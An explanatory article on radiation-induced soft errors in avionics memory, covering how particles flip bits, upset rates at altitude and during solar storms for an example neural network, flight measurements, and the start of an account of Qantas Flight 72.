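# Radiation-induced soft errors in avionics and other computers, and their effect on machine-learning systems

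## What is a soft error and how does a particle flip a bit?

A soft error is a wrong value in an undamaged electronic circuit. For example, a memory cell that held a 1 now holds a 0, or the reverse, but the cell works normally once the computer writes the correct value back. The cause is usually a single energetic particle passing through or near the cell. Some of these particles come from space by way of the atmosphere, and others from traces of radioactive material in the chip and its packaging.

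Soft errors occur in all kinds of computers, but they matter especially in avionics, the electronic systems of an aircraft, because an airliner at cruising altitude has much less air above it to absorb radiation than a computer on the ground does. Avionics designers have dealt with the problem for decades, while machine learning is a newer concern. A neural network may hold millions or billions of stored numbers. A flipped bit might have no effect, or it might change the network's answer without anyone noticing, since the answers are often hard to check.

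O'Gorman, Ross and colleagues (1996), in *Field testing for cosmic ray soft errors in semiconductor memories*, defined a soft error as one in which the data read from an address differ from the data stored there, but the chip has no physical damage and functions normally afterwards. Soft errors are therefore hard to investigate, because a technician who later opens the equipment may find nothing wrong. In *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2021), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency warns that a crew may report a malfunction that a re-test does not reproduce, which is then recorded in the aircraft's technical log as "no fault found".

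### From a cosmic ray to a flipped bit

Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei, mostly protons, that reach the Earth at very high speed, mostly from beyond the solar system. When one strikes a nucleus in the upper atmosphere, it starts a cascade of collisions that produces secondary particles. *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits*, a lecture by Rauch, a retired IBM engineer, puts their number at millions or billions. Neutrons dominate among the particles that reach the Earth's surface.

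A neutron carries no electric charge, so it penetrates far and can disturb a circuit only by hitting a nucleus. Sometimes it just knocks a silicon nucleus a few micrometres out of place. More often, when a neutron causes an upset, it has broken the nucleus apart, a process called spallation. In an example from Rauch, a neutron hits a silicon-28 nucleus, which throws out two protons and two neutrons and leaves an unstable magnesium-25 nucleus. The magnesium then breaks up into another neutron, three helium nuclei and a carbon nucleus.

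Most of these fragments carry charge. As they slow down, they knock electrons loose from the silicon atoms along their path, and each freed electron leaves behind a "hole", a vacancy that behaves like a positive charge. Every million electronvolts (MeV) of energy lost in silicon frees about 275,000 electrons, or 44 femtocoulombs of charge (a femtocoulomb, fC, is 10⁻¹⁵ coulombs). Without an electric field, the electrons and holes would recombine, but the field near a transistor pulls them apart and sweeps some of them into the circuit as a brief pulse of current. The track can also stretch the field deeper into the silicon, an effect called funnelling, so that the circuit collects more charge more quickly.

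The bit flips only if enough charge arrives. *Process management for avionics* (2016), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the critical charge as the smallest charge that will cause a single-event effect if injected or deposited in the sensitive part of the device. A single-event effect is any change or failure that one particle causes in an electronic device. A single-event upset is a single-event effect in which a stored bit flips.

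Each cell of static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside processors, consists mainly of two inverters. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so each holds the other in its state. A current pulse pushes the voltage at one output toward the opposite value. If the disturbance is large enough and lasts long enough, the other inverter switches, and its new output reinforces the disturbance. The cell settles into the opposite state, which is as stable as the original.

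Very little charge is needed to flip a bit. Chatterjee (2020), in *From MOSFETs to FinFETs*, cites simulations in which the critical charge of a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit inside a processor, fell from 1.8 fC in the 28-nanometre manufacturing generation to 0.9 fC in the 16-nanometre generation. The lower figure is about 5,600 electrons. A fragment that loses 1 MeV frees nearly fifty times that much charge, so whether the bit flips depends largely on how close the track passes to the circuit and how much of the charge the circuit collects.

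Critical charge alone is a poor guide to error rates. In SRAM, the sensitive area is the drain, or output terminal, of whichever transistor is switched off, and particles hit a larger drain more often. *A 65-nm Reliable 6T CMOS SRAM Cell with Minimum Size Transistors* (2024) cites an experiment in which one cell had a 40% higher alpha-particle error rate than a cell with minimum-size transistors, despite having a higher critical charge.

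### Alpha particles and slow neutrons

An alpha particle is a helium nucleus that a heavy radioactive atom emits as it decays. Uranium and thorium, present as impurities in chip materials, start long chains of such decays. According to Rauch, most of the resulting alpha particles have energies between 4 and 10 MeV and travel only 20 to 50 micrometres in silicon, which concentrates the charge they generate close to the transistors. Beta particles, the electrons from radioactive decay, spread their charge over several millimetres and cause no upsets in ordinary chips.

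Alpha particles brought soft errors to the industry's attention. In the late 1970s, random failures appeared in a 4-kilobit Intel memory chip introduced in 1974. Two Intel researchers, May and Woods, traced them in 1978 to the ceramic lid of the package. *Alpha-Particle-Induced Soft Errors in Dynamic Memories* (1979) reported that packaging materials contained uranium and thorium at parts-per-million levels, and that a single alpha particle could upset a stored bit. According to Rauch, the lid supplier's plant in Colorado used water polluted by uranium mine tailings upstream. The lids gave off 200 to 700 alpha particles per square centimetre every thousand hours, compared with 20 to 50 for typical ceramic. Purer materials have since reduced the problem, at some cost, but manufacturers still need to monitor what suppliers deliver.

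Slow neutrons cause upsets by a different route. After many collisions, a neutron has only the energy of the thermal motion around it, far too little to break a silicon nucleus. But a nucleus of boron-10, an isotope that makes up a fifth of natural boron, can absorb such a thermal neutron and split. In 94% of cases, this produces an alpha particle of 1.47 MeV and a lithium nucleus of 0.84 MeV. Both travel at most about 5 micrometres in silicon, according to the *Cumulative Reports of the SoNDe Project July 2017* (2017), so the boron has to be very near the cell to flip its bit.

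For years, manufacturers used a boron-rich glass as an insulating layer directly above the transistors. Rauch describes tests from 2000 in which Baumann and Smith of Texas Instruments exposed SRAM chips to a beam of cold neutrons. Newer-generation chips without the glass had an error rate about 1,500 times lower than chips with it. The chips with the glass had a projected error rate in the field about five times the rate from high-energy neutrons.

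Chips made without the glass can still contain some boron. *Calculation of the High-Energy Neutron Flux for Anticipating Errors and Recovery Techniques* (2022) summarises beam tests on commercial processors, graphics chips and a programmable logic chip. High-energy neutrons remained the main cause of errors, but thermal neutrons accounted for up to 59% of the total for some applications on some devices. That figure is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to a typical part, but it means that a designer who has not tested a particular chip has no good reason to ignore thermal neutrons. IEC's *Process management for avionics* (2014), a companion part of the same standard, treats them as a second mechanism for upsets in aircraft.

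### The evidence for cosmic rays

In 1975 Binder, Smith and Holman of Hughes Aircraft attributed upsets in satellite electronics to heavy nuclei in cosmic rays. Four years later James Ziegler of IBM and William Lanford of Yale predicted that cosmic rays would also upset memory on the ground. Some of the evidence already existed but had not been recognized. *Influence from the stars on supercomputer memories first discovered in Cray-1 SN1* (2023) describes records of bit flips from the Cray-1 supercomputer that Los Alamos National Laboratory installed in 1976. A later analysis found that their rate matched what atmospheric neutrons would produce.

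IBM tested the effect of cosmic rays directly by using rock to shield memory chips from them. O'Gorman and colleagues first ran 864 memory modules near sea level for 4,671 hours and recorded 24 errors, a rate of 5,950 FIT (failures per billion device-hours). They then ran the same modules for 5,863 hours in a vault under about 20 metres of rock and recorded no errors. Alpha particles from the chips and electrical noise in the tester would both have continued underground, so neither can explain more than a small part of the original 24 errors. In a separate experiment on a different memory chip, the cosmic-ray error rate in Leadville, Colorado, at an altitude of 3.1 kilometres, was more than ten times the rate at sea level.

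The vocabulary dates from the same years and is inconsistent. Ziegler recalls in *Trends in Electronic Reliability* that Intel used the term "soft fails", while the US Naval Research Laboratory coined "single event upset", which became common among space and military engineers.

### Why some memories flip more easily than others

Engineers express a device's sensitivity as a cross-section, which is the number of upsets divided by the number of particles that crossed each square centimetre. The result is an area, roughly the size of the target that the device presents to the particles. *Trikarenos* (2024) tested a 28-nanometre processor in a neutron beam. The beam delivered 6.88 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre to about 2.56 million bits of SRAM and produced 18,786 errors, giving a cross-section of 1.08 × 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres per bit.

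Rauch ranks SRAM as the most sensitive of the common circuit types. Latches, the storage circuits that make up processor registers, are second because their critical charge is higher. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of most computers, is third, and logic that stores nothing is last.

DRAM stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. Early designs were less robust because they held that charge in the body of the silicon, where it was exposed to any particle track passing underneath. Ziegler explains that manufacturers ran out of room on the surface and began to build capacitors upward in stacks or downward in trenches, and some of these designs kept the stored charge out of the silicon body. Over 15 years the error rate per bit fell by a factor of a million. In Ziegler's example, a 32-megabyte memory built from 1985 chips would fail about once every eight hours, while one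 built from chips of the early 2000s might run for a century without an error. The gain was uneven, with error rates varying more than a thousandfold among 21 different 16-megabit chips from nine vendors, so knowing only that a chip is DRAM is little help in predicting its error rate.

Flash memory keeps its contents without power by trapping charge in an insulating layer. It has no feedback loop for a current pulse to upset, so a particle can change the reading only by removing enough of the trapped charge. *Thermal Neutron Measurements with an Unpowered, Miniature, Solid-State Device* (2021) describes a neutron detector that uses this effect. A layer enriched in boron-10 sits next to a charge-trapping cell, and each time the boron captures a neutron, the resulting fragments neutralise some of the stored charge, even with the power off. Ordinary flash chips have no such layer, but the detector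 shows that a memory can lose data while unpowered.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the user defines after manufacture by loading a pattern of configuration bits. In the most common type, these bits are stored in SRAM. They are no easier to flip than bits in other SRAM, but a flip can change the circuit itself by disconnecting a wire or turning one logic function into another. Every later calculation that uses that part of the chip may then be wrong until the system reloads the configuration.

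### What smaller transistors change

Shrinking a transistor has two opposing effects on how often bits flip. The cell holds less charge at a lower voltage, so it takes less charge to flip it. But the cell also occupies less silicon, so fewer particles hit it and it collects less charge from those that do. Measurements are needed to determine which effect is larger.

In SRAM, shrinking the cells has mostly lowered the error rate per bit, because each cell is a smaller target. Chatterjee reports that the rate fell from one generation to the next between 40 and 7 nanometres. The drop was especially large when manufacturers moved to the FinFET, a transistor whose channel is a thin upright fin with a narrow connection to the silicon below. The decline has not been steady. Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER*, found a lower rate per bit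 at 3 nanometres than at 5, contrary to the trend between 7 and 5. They also found that the rate at 3 nanometres rises exponentially as the supply voltage falls, which is a drawback of lowering the voltage to save power. Manufacturers are now moving to gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel. Simulations in *Self-Heating and Radiation Hardness Studies of 3nm GAA-FET-Based SRAM* (2026) suggest that some such cells would withstand the densest track that a single alpha particle can leave.

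Error rates per chip have not fallen as rates per bit have, because designers use the space they save to add more bits. Ziegler found that the SRAM error rate per bit fell about tenfold over roughly 15 years while the number of bits per chip rose a thousandfold, so the error rate per chip rose about a hundredfold. For later generations, Chatterjee found that the rate per chip was roughly level, but the rate for whole systems was still rising as they took on more chips. The European regulator says that shrinking components have made aircraft electronics more susceptible. The growth in bits and chips makes that plausible for all the electronics in an aircraft taken together, though the measurements mostly contradict it for a single bit of SRAM.

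Ziegler calculated that the median energy of the neutrons responsible for SRAM upsets fell from 900 MeV for chips made in 1988 to 80 MeV for chips made in 2000, so the newer chips were vulnerable to lower-energy neutrons. Dyer and colleagues (2018) add in *Extreme Atmospheric Radiation Environments and Single Event Effects* that below 65 nanometres, even protons, electrons and muons (short-lived, heavier relatives of the electron) can upset a cell directly, without first breaking a nucleus.

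One particle may also flip several neighbouring cells. This matters because the common error-correcting codes, which store extra bits alongside the data, can repair only one flipped bit in each word of memory. O'Gorman and colleagues saw as many as five errors from a single event in the 1980s, and cells now sit far closer together. Sources disagree about how much worse the problem has become. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) states that in SRAM below 40 nanometres more than 40% of particle impacts flip several bits. Measurements in *Characterization of Single Bit and Multiple Cell Soft Error Events* show both single and multiple upsets falling as transistors shrink, and falling significantly further with FinFETs. The two claims are compatible in principle, since multiple upsets could grow as a share of a shrinking total. But Chatterjee also found a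 lower share of multiple upsets at 16 nanometres than in older flat transistors, so the 40% figure should not be applied to current chips without testing.

### Which single-event effects are soft?

A particle can also affect a chip in ways other than an upset. IEC classifies these other effects by what it takes to recover from them. A firm error persists until someone reboots the system or cycles its power. A hard error is damage that remains after a reboot or power cycle.

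| Effect | What happens | What restores the device | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-event upset | One stored bit flips | Writing the correct value | Soft |
| Multiple-cell upset | One particle flips several neighbouring cells | Writing the correct values | Soft |
| Single-event transient | A brief voltage pulse runs through a circuit and may reach a latch, which stores it as a wrong value | Recomputing the result | Soft |
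| Functional interrupt | A strike on a control register, clock or reset line stops the chip from operating properly | A reset or power cycle | Firm |
| Latch-up | Charge opens an unintended path through the chip, and a large current flows | A power cycle, if the current has not destroyed the chip | Firm or hard |
| Burnout | A runaway current destroys a power transistor | Replacing the part | Hard |

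Destructive effects occur outside the laboratory. Dyer and colleagues mention a 4-megabit SRAM chip, apparently fitted in some avionics, that suffered latch-ups from ordinary background cosmic rays. They also cite neutron-beam tests in which six of eight power transistors burned out. Preventing such failures depends on choosing and testing parts, because changing a neural network cannot protect a transistor from burning out.

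### From a flipped bit to a wrong answer

Most flipped bits cause no harm, and the field of dependable computing has terms for the stages at which their effects can stop. A fault is the cause of the problem, in this case the flipped bit. An error is a wrong value that the fault produces in the running program. A failure occurs when the system delivers something other than what its users need. Usage varies, however. "Soft error", an older term from the chip industry, refers to the flipped bit, and IEC uses "error" for problems inside a component and "fault" for problems in an aircraft function.

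A fault can end in three ways. It is masked if it disappears before it changes the output, perhaps because the program overwrites the cell before reading it. It causes silent data corruption if the system delivers a wrong result with no warning, as when a bit flip changes a stored altitude reading and the display shows the wrong value. It causes a detected unrecoverable error if the system crashes, hangs or raises an alarm about an error it cannot correct. Silent corruption can be more dangerous than a crash, which at least alerts the crew or a backup computer to the problem.

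Good design can keep many faults from causing failures. In a neutron test, the fault-tolerant processor *Trikarenos* had 18,786 memory errors and 13 recoverable events in its triplicated processor cores, but no system crashes.

A neural network performs arithmetic in layers, and a particle can flip bits in its weights or its activations. The weights are numbers set during training and kept in memory from one use to the next. The activations are the intermediate values that each layer computes from the current input and passes to the next layer. Inference is running the trained network on a new input to obtain an output. A flip in a stored weight can therefore affect every inference until the system reloads that weight, whereas a flip in an activation normally affects only one.

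## How often do upsets occur at flight altitude?

The expected number of upsets in a memory is the product of three quantities:

upsets per hour = number of bits × cross-section per bit × flux

The designer knows the number of bits, and a beam test measures each bit's cross-section, or target area. The flux, the number of particles that cross one square centimetre in an hour, depends on the aircraft's position and on solar activity.

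Engineers usually count only neutrons above 10 MeV. Cross-sections commonly level off above that energy and fall rapidly below it, so one cross-section and one flux give a reasonable estimate of the upset rate (Dyer et al., 2018). This method leaves out thermal neutrons, and it works better for older chips than for recent ones, which lower-energy neutrons can also upset. The 2016 edition of the IEC standard therefore added an annex for small-geometry components, with neutron fluxes above several energy thresholds.

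Flight measurements support the formula. Taber and Normand (1995), in *Investigation and Characterization of SEU Effects and Hardening Strategies in Avionics*, wrote a known pattern into battery-powered SRAM chips, flew them and read the chips out after landing. They also collected upset records from military aircraft computers that used the same chip, and measured the chip's cross-section in neutron beams. The calculated rates mostly matched the measured ones to within a factor of two across different altitudes, latitudes and operating voltages.

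### Altitude, latitude and the solar cycle

The conventional reference flux at sea level is about 13 neutrons above 10 MeV per square centimetre per hour. The nominal figure for avionics, at 40,000 feet (12.2 kilometres) and 45° latitude, is about 6,000, or roughly 460 times as many. Calculations by Dyer and colleagues are roughly consistent with the avionics figure. They put the flux during the solar storm of February 1956 at about 6 million, some thousand times the normal background, which implies a background of about 6,000.

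The neutron flux rises with altitude as the air above thins, then falls at altitudes where there is too little air for the cascades that produce the neutrons to develop. Davis, Ryden and colleagues (2022) place the maximum at about 65,000 feet in *The Variation of Radiation Effective Dose Rates and Single Event Effect Rates*. Most airliners fly well below that, so their upset rate increases as they climb.

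Latitude matters because the Earth's magnetic field deflects some incoming charged particles. Whether a particle gets through depends on its rigidity, which is its momentum divided by its charge, measured in gigavolts (GV). The lowest rigidity that reaches a given place is the cut-off rigidity. It is close to zero near the magnetic poles, where almost all particles get through. Davis and colleagues calculated a cut-off of about 3 GV for 50° north on the Greenwich meridian in calm conditions. Protection depends on magnetic rather than geographic latitude, so a flight over Canada has less protection than one at the same geographic latitude over Europe.

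Radiation from ordinary cosmic rays is only modestly stronger at high latitudes than at middle latitudes. Fan Lei, Clive Dyer and Keith Ryden of the University of Surrey modelled the difference in a study published in August 2026. A news summary of the study, 24tv.ua's *Представляют ли экстремальные солнечные бури угрозу для самолетов и их пассажиров*, gives dose rates at about 40,000 feet, in the absence of a solar storm, of 8.43 microsieverts per hour over the pole and 6.83 at middle latitudes. Microsieverts measure potential harm to people, so these figures are only a proxy for upset rates, but the same particle showers cause both the dose and the upsets.

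The background also changes slowly over the Sun's 11-year cycle. It falls as solar activity rises, because an active Sun's magnetic field keeps more cosmic rays out of the solar system (Dyer, Ryden and colleagues, *The Importance Of Single Event Effects For Atmospheric Radiation Scales*). Solar storms are therefore more likely in the years when the background is lowest.

### A 25-megabyte network

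A neural network with 25 million one-byte weights, held in SRAM without error correction, occupies 2 × 10⁸ bits. At 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres per bit, the value Dyer and colleagues used in 2018, the whole network has a cross-section of 10⁻⁵ square centimetres. A flux of 6,000 particles per square centimetre per hour would then cause 0.06 upsets per hour, or one about every 17 hours of flight. On the ground, the same memory would have one upset about every 320 days.

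On a ten-hour flight, the chance of at least one flipped bit is about 45%. A fleet of 1,000 such aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would have around 600 upsets a day. The formula estimates the number of flipped bits rather than wrong answers, and most flips would probably do no harm. But if a system loads its network only once, before take-off, any flipped weight stays flipped for the rest of the flight.

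The choice of memory can move the result a long way:

- **A newer SRAM.** The 28-nanometre memory in *Trikarenos* had a cross-section of 1.08 × 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres per bit, which lowers the rate to about 0.013 per hour, or one upset every 77 hours.
- **A more sensitive SRAM.** Dyer and colleagues mention devices some ten times worse than their 2018 value, which would give 0.6 per hour. Thermal neutrons can add a similar increase in chips of that generation.
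- **An old SRAM.** Taber and Normand measured about 3 × 10⁻⁸ upsets per bit per day at 30,000 feet in 64-kilobit chips. A network of this size would have 0.25 upsets per hour in that memory, even at the lower altitude.
- **DRAM.** Ziegler's example of a 32-megabyte memory that might run for a century on the ground corresponds to one upset in roughly 2,400 flight hours for this network, if cosmic rays caused all the errors.

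The DRAM estimate is the least certain because the chips in Ziegler's comparison varied widely. A designer who needs a number for a safety assessment has to test the actual part. For rough planning, 0.06 upsets per hour is a reasonable figure for unprotected SRAM. The rate is proportional to the network's size, so a one-gigabyte network in the same memory would have 2.4 upsets per hour.

### The storm of February 1956

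Solar storms are harder to plan for than the background because they can multiply the flux within minutes. Most have little effect at flight altitude. A storm can produce a ground level enhancement, a burst of solar particles strong enough to raise neutron counts at the Earth's surface, only if it has a substantial number of particles above about 300 MeV. According to Davis and colleagues, instruments had recorded only 73 of these events by 2022, and they last several days at most.

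The largest recorded rise in neutron counts from a solar particle event came on 23 February 1956, when the count in Leeds, England, rose by 4,581% within 15 minutes. Some observers switched their monitors off, thinking they were faulty. Ottawa had weaker magnetic shielding than Leeds, but its count rose by only 2,802%. The counts differed because the first particles travelled along the magnetic field lines between the Sun and the Earth and arrived mainly from one direction, so some places received far more than others.

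In a 2018 paper, Dyer and colleagues used the ground records to estimate how the storm would have affected electronics in flight. They took an existing estimate of the incoming protons' energies and used a computer model, MAIRE, to calculate the secondary particles at each altitude. The model predicted a rise of 2,372% at Leeds, about half of what the monitor had recorded, because the proton estimate described the later phase of the storm, when particles arrived evenly from all directions. They therefore multiplied the fluxes by 1.9.

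At 40,000 feet and 80° north, the estimated exposure in the worst hour was 5.8 million neutrons and 0.5 million protons per square centimetre. A gigabyte of the example SRAM would have had 2,520 upsets in that hour. The 25-megabyte network would have had 63, about one a minute. The rate would have been roughly three times that during the first few minutes, when the flux peaked.

Latitude and altitude matter much more in such a storm than on an ordinary day, because solar particles have less energy than most cosmic rays. At 40,000 feet, the calculated flux was 18 times lower over London than at 80° north, so the same network would have had fewer than four upsets in the hour. At 80° north, descending from 40,000 to 20,000 feet would have cut the flux by a factor of 15.

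Solar storms can weaken London's protection. They often disturb the Earth's magnetic field, which lowers the cut-off rigidity and lets more particles in. Davis and colleagues found that the atmosphere has a polar region of high radiation and an equatorial region of low radiation, separated by a transition a few degrees of latitude wide. A disturbed field pushes this transition toward the equator, and in an extreme storm it might approach 50° north, about the latitude of London, Paris and Frankfurt. Many transatlantic flights cross the transition, so their exposure is especially hard to predict.

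### Why the newer estimate is higher

The August 2026 study by Lei, Dyer and Ryden compared the 1956 storm with much older ones that left traces in tree rings and ice. The University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* reports a rise from a few upsets per hour to thousands. For one gigabyte at about 40,000 feet over the pole, 24tv.ua gives about four upsets per hour in quiet conditions, 4,000 at the peak of the 1956 storm, and 75,000 in the largest ancient storm, around 7176 BC. For the 25-megabyte network, these rates come to 0.1, 100 and nearly 1,900 per hour.

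The estimate for 1956 has risen from 2,520 to roughly 4,000 upsets per gigabyte-hour. The most likely reason is a newer reconstruction of the storm's proton energies, published in 2023, which Dyer and colleagues used with MAIRE in an earlier version of their warning scale. But a new reconstruction of one storm cannot explain why the rate in quiet conditions is also higher, at about four upsets per gigabyte-hour compared with the 2.5 or so implied by the 2018 figures. The later calculation may also assume a slightly more sensitive memory, but both quiet figures are rounded, so the comparison is weak evidence. The difference between the 1956 estimates is a factor of 1.6, which matters little in practice because Dyer and colleagues say that a real SRAM can be five times better or worse than their average one.

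The frequency of such storms is less certain than their size. The 2018 paper estimated that a storm like the one in February 1956 occurs every 40 to 70 years, and one four times as strong about every 150 years. The paper calls its method tentative because it combines a few decades of direct measurements with a few ancient events.

### The storm of 11 November 2025

Researchers got their best measurements so far from a much smaller storm on 11 November 2025, when a powerful solar flare caused the 77th recorded ground level enhancement. Dyer described it to The Watchers (2025) as the strongest since December 2006. Teams in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands launched weather balloons with radiation sensors, while ground monitors and instruments on two airliners also took readings.

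The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, sets the thresholds for its radiation warnings at 30 microsieverts per hour ("moderate") and 80 ("severe"). MeteoWeb's *Tempesta solare, palloni sonda e aerei hanno misurato le radiazioni nell’atmosfera* (2026) reports that during a solar storm, a balloon launched from Lerwick, in the Shetland Islands, measured radiation above the moderate threshold at the altitudes of business jets and about twice the severe threshold at those of supersonic aircraft. Infobae's *Cómo una tormenta solar extraordinaria expuso problemas en los sistemas de alerta* (2026) gives these altitudes as 14,600 and 18,000 metres. Balloons launched from south-west England and the Netherlands measured no significant increase.

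Researchers disagree about how severe the storm was for ordinary airliners. In *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*, a set of slides from March 2026, Dyer, Ryden and colleagues rate it severe at 43,000 feet near the north coast of the United Kingdom. Fuller and Klein (2026) rate it only moderate at 46,000 feet. The balloon's readings don't resolve this disagreement, because it reached 40,000 feet at about noon, when the radiation had already fallen to a quarter of its peak. The severe rating therefore depends on modelling and on scaling the balloon's reading up to the peak.

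The two airliners were also late. One, a Boeing 777, left London for New York at 11:45 UTC and received 42.6% more radiation than on comparable flights. Its dose rate peaked at about 15 microsieverts per hour, half the moderate threshold. The other left later and recorded no significant increase. Early estimates that some transatlantic flights received about twice their usual dose may be right for aircraft that were further north or already in the air.

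*UK probe detects highest level of solar radiation spike in 20 years* (Sankaran, 2025) reports an estimate of about 60 upsets per hour per gigabyte during the storm, which it puts at about 2% of the 1956 event. At that rate, the 25-megabyte network would have had about 1.5 upsets per hour. According to ESA's *When the Sun disrupts aviation*, the agency's space weather coordinator said that no major effects on aviation had come to light. The Airbus A320 incident that led to a mass recall happened on 30 October, twelve days before this storm.

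ICAO's warning centres issued no radiation advisory, according to Dyer and colleagues. In a message reproduced in their slides, the centre on duty announced at 10:49 UTC that a disruption to high-frequency radio had ended and that no further advisories would follow. A French system had detected the radiation enhancement half an hour earlier, at 10:18, according to Fuller and Klein. Dyer and colleagues suggest that the duty centre may have relied on neutron monitors in the southern hemisphere, where the increase was smaller.

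### A proposed radiation scale

The Surrey researchers want to replace the existing warnings with a five-level scale designed for aviation. It would combine readings from neutron monitors on the ground with satellite counts of protons above 500 MeV. The top level is a storm as strong as the one in February 1956. The table shows the version in the March 2026 slides, for 40,000 feet at high latitude, with an added column for the 25-megabyte network.

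| Level | Strength relative to February 1956 | Dose per hour | Upsets per gigabyte-hour | Upsets per hour, 25-megabyte network | Expected frequency | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR1, minor | 0.003 | 30 µSv | 13 | 0.3 | Every year | Add the dose to annual records |
| AR2, moderate | 0.01 | 80 µSv | 42 | 1 | Every 3 years | Strongly consider avoiding action |
| AR3, strong | 0.1 | 700 µSv | 418 | 10 | Every 12 years | Avoid if possible |
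| AR4, severe | 0.5 | 3,500 µSv | 2,087 | 52 | Every 30 years | Avoidance highly recommended |
| AR5, extreme | 1 | 7,000 µSv | 4,176 | 104 | Every 50 to 70 years | Avoidance mandatory |

ICAO's two thresholds match the bottom two levels. Under the present system, a storm like the one in November 2025 and one fifty times stronger could both count as "severe", although the first might cause one or two upsets an hour in a given memory and the second might cause a hundred.

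Dyer also argues that current alerts are unreliable, saying in the University of Surrey announcement that those based on low-energy protons give at least ten false alarms for every true one. The physical reasoning is sound, because the American S-scale for solar radiation storms, which runs from S1 to S5, is based on protons above 10 MeV, and most of these never get deep enough into the atmosphere to affect an aircraft. Recent storms also fit his argument. The storm on 19 January 2026 reached S4 but did not register on the proposed scale, while the one in November 2025 reached only S2 but would have rated between AR2 and AR3.

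The exact ratio deserves more caution because Dyer co-authored the proposed replacement and the announcement gives no count of alerts. The closest supporting figure is an estimate by Dyer and colleagues that only 10% of S4 and S5 storms would reach AR4 or AR5, which means nine false alarms for each true one. This estimate covers only the strongest storms. But the current system can also miss a real event, as it did in November 2025, so the case for a new scale does not depend on the ratio.

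A better scale would help only if pilots heard about a storm in time to descend or turn toward the equator. Such manoeuvres can reduce the dose rate. When Concorde flew from New York to London during a storm in September 1989, its peak dose rate was about a fifth of what it would have been on the most direct route, according to the slides by Dyer and colleagues. The automated Japanese system in *Estimation of Global increase of radiation dose rates* (2026) now uses satellite and ground data to calculate dose rates around the world within minutes.

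Nobody can yet forecast solar storms, and the 1956 storm took only 48 seconds to rise. Even a perfect alert would reach the cockpit after the highest upset rates had begun. European certification guidance still relies on advance notice and rerouting to deal with solar storms, so in the first minutes of a large one, the electronics may face upset rates that their designers never had to consider.

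## What have upsets done to real aircraft?

By the late 1980s it was clear that neutrons could flip bits, but hardly anyone had measured how often this happened in flight. Taber and Normand describe an experiment that measured the rate using battery-powered SRAM chips. In 1988 and early 1989, IBM engineers flew the chips aboard a Boeing E-3 radar aircraft and a NASA ER-2, a research aircraft that flies nearly twice as high as an airliner. They kept similar boards of chips on the ground for comparison.

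| Where the chips were | Altitude | Upsets counted | Upsets per bit per day | Relative to the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | Near sea level | 11 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| E-3, United States | 26,000 to 40,000 ft | 11 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | About 30 |
| ER-2, California | 65,000 ft | 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | About 70 |
| ER-2, Norway and north to 82° | 65,000 ft | 57 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | About 150 |

The rates exclude upsets that probably happened on the ground or in shipping between test flights, including 8 of the 20 for California. The counts are small, and the E-3 rate, which is based on about ten upsets, could easily be wrong by a third. But the rate rose with both altitude and latitude, as expected if cosmic rays caused the upsets, and there is no obvious reason for electrical interference inside an aircraft to follow that pattern. Detectors on the Norwegian flights also recorded too few heavy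 ions to explain more than about a tenth of the upsets, so neutrons probably caused the rest.

Battery power made these chips about 3.5 times more sensitive than they would be in a working computer. Records from military aircraft over Europe avoid this problem because they come from working computers. Each aircraft's computer had 1,560 of the chips, and its error-correcting code logged the single-bit errors it found. Over 118 flights totaling 783 hours, there were 136 upsets, or about one every six hours. A few flights had five upsets, and about a third had none.

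Those errors did no harm because the computer corrected them. But Dyer and colleagues mention an autopilot that developed a fault about once every 200 flight hours. Its designers changed it after the faults turned out to vary with altitude and latitude. In 1991 an operator also withdrew a computer for testing because errors had accumulated in its SRAM.

A 1996 experiment by the Swedish manufacturer Saab found one upset every 200 flight hours in 4 megabits of SRAM, and 2% of the upsets affected more than one bit. If 4 megabits was the total memory aboard, that is 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ upsets per bit per day, almost exactly the rate Taber and Normand measured at normal voltage at 30,000 feet. So by the mid-1990s there was little doubt that aircraft memories had upsets regularly. It is much harder to show that an upset caused any particular accident.

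### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when it twice pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. The first time, it dropped 690 feet in 23 seconds and threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The second drop was 400 feet. The drops injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

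*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, gives the fullest account. The trouble began in one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units, which measure quantities such as airspeed, altitude and pitch and send them to other computers. Two minutes before the first drop, unit 1 began to send brief wrong values, or spikes, which it marked as valid. Its processor was probably pairing one measurement's value with another's label, so the unit sent the wrong measurement as the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The other two units worked normally throughout.

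With three units, the flight control computers should have been able to outvote a faulty one. For most measurements they used the middle of the three values, which makes a single wild reading harmless. They treated angle of attack differently because two of its three sensors sat close together on the right side of the fuselage, and both could misread if the aircraft flew slightly sideways. The computers therefore used the average of units 1 and 2, with a filter to catch errors:

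1. If unit 1 or unit 2 strayed too far from the middle value of the three, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
2. If a unit's reading stayed wrong for more than a second, the computers rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were up, the computers took one fresh average of units 1 and 2 without comparing it with unit 3.

A spike shorter than a second started the 1.2-second hold without getting the unit rejected, and if another spike was present when the hold ended, it entered the average unchecked. In Airbus's reconstruction of the first drop, the true angle was 2.3° and the spikes read 50.6°, giving an average of about 26°, an angle at which an airliner would be stalling. Two protective functions, one adding 4° and the other 6°, moved the elevators to push the nose down. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the computers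 did not act on this input for nearly two seconds.

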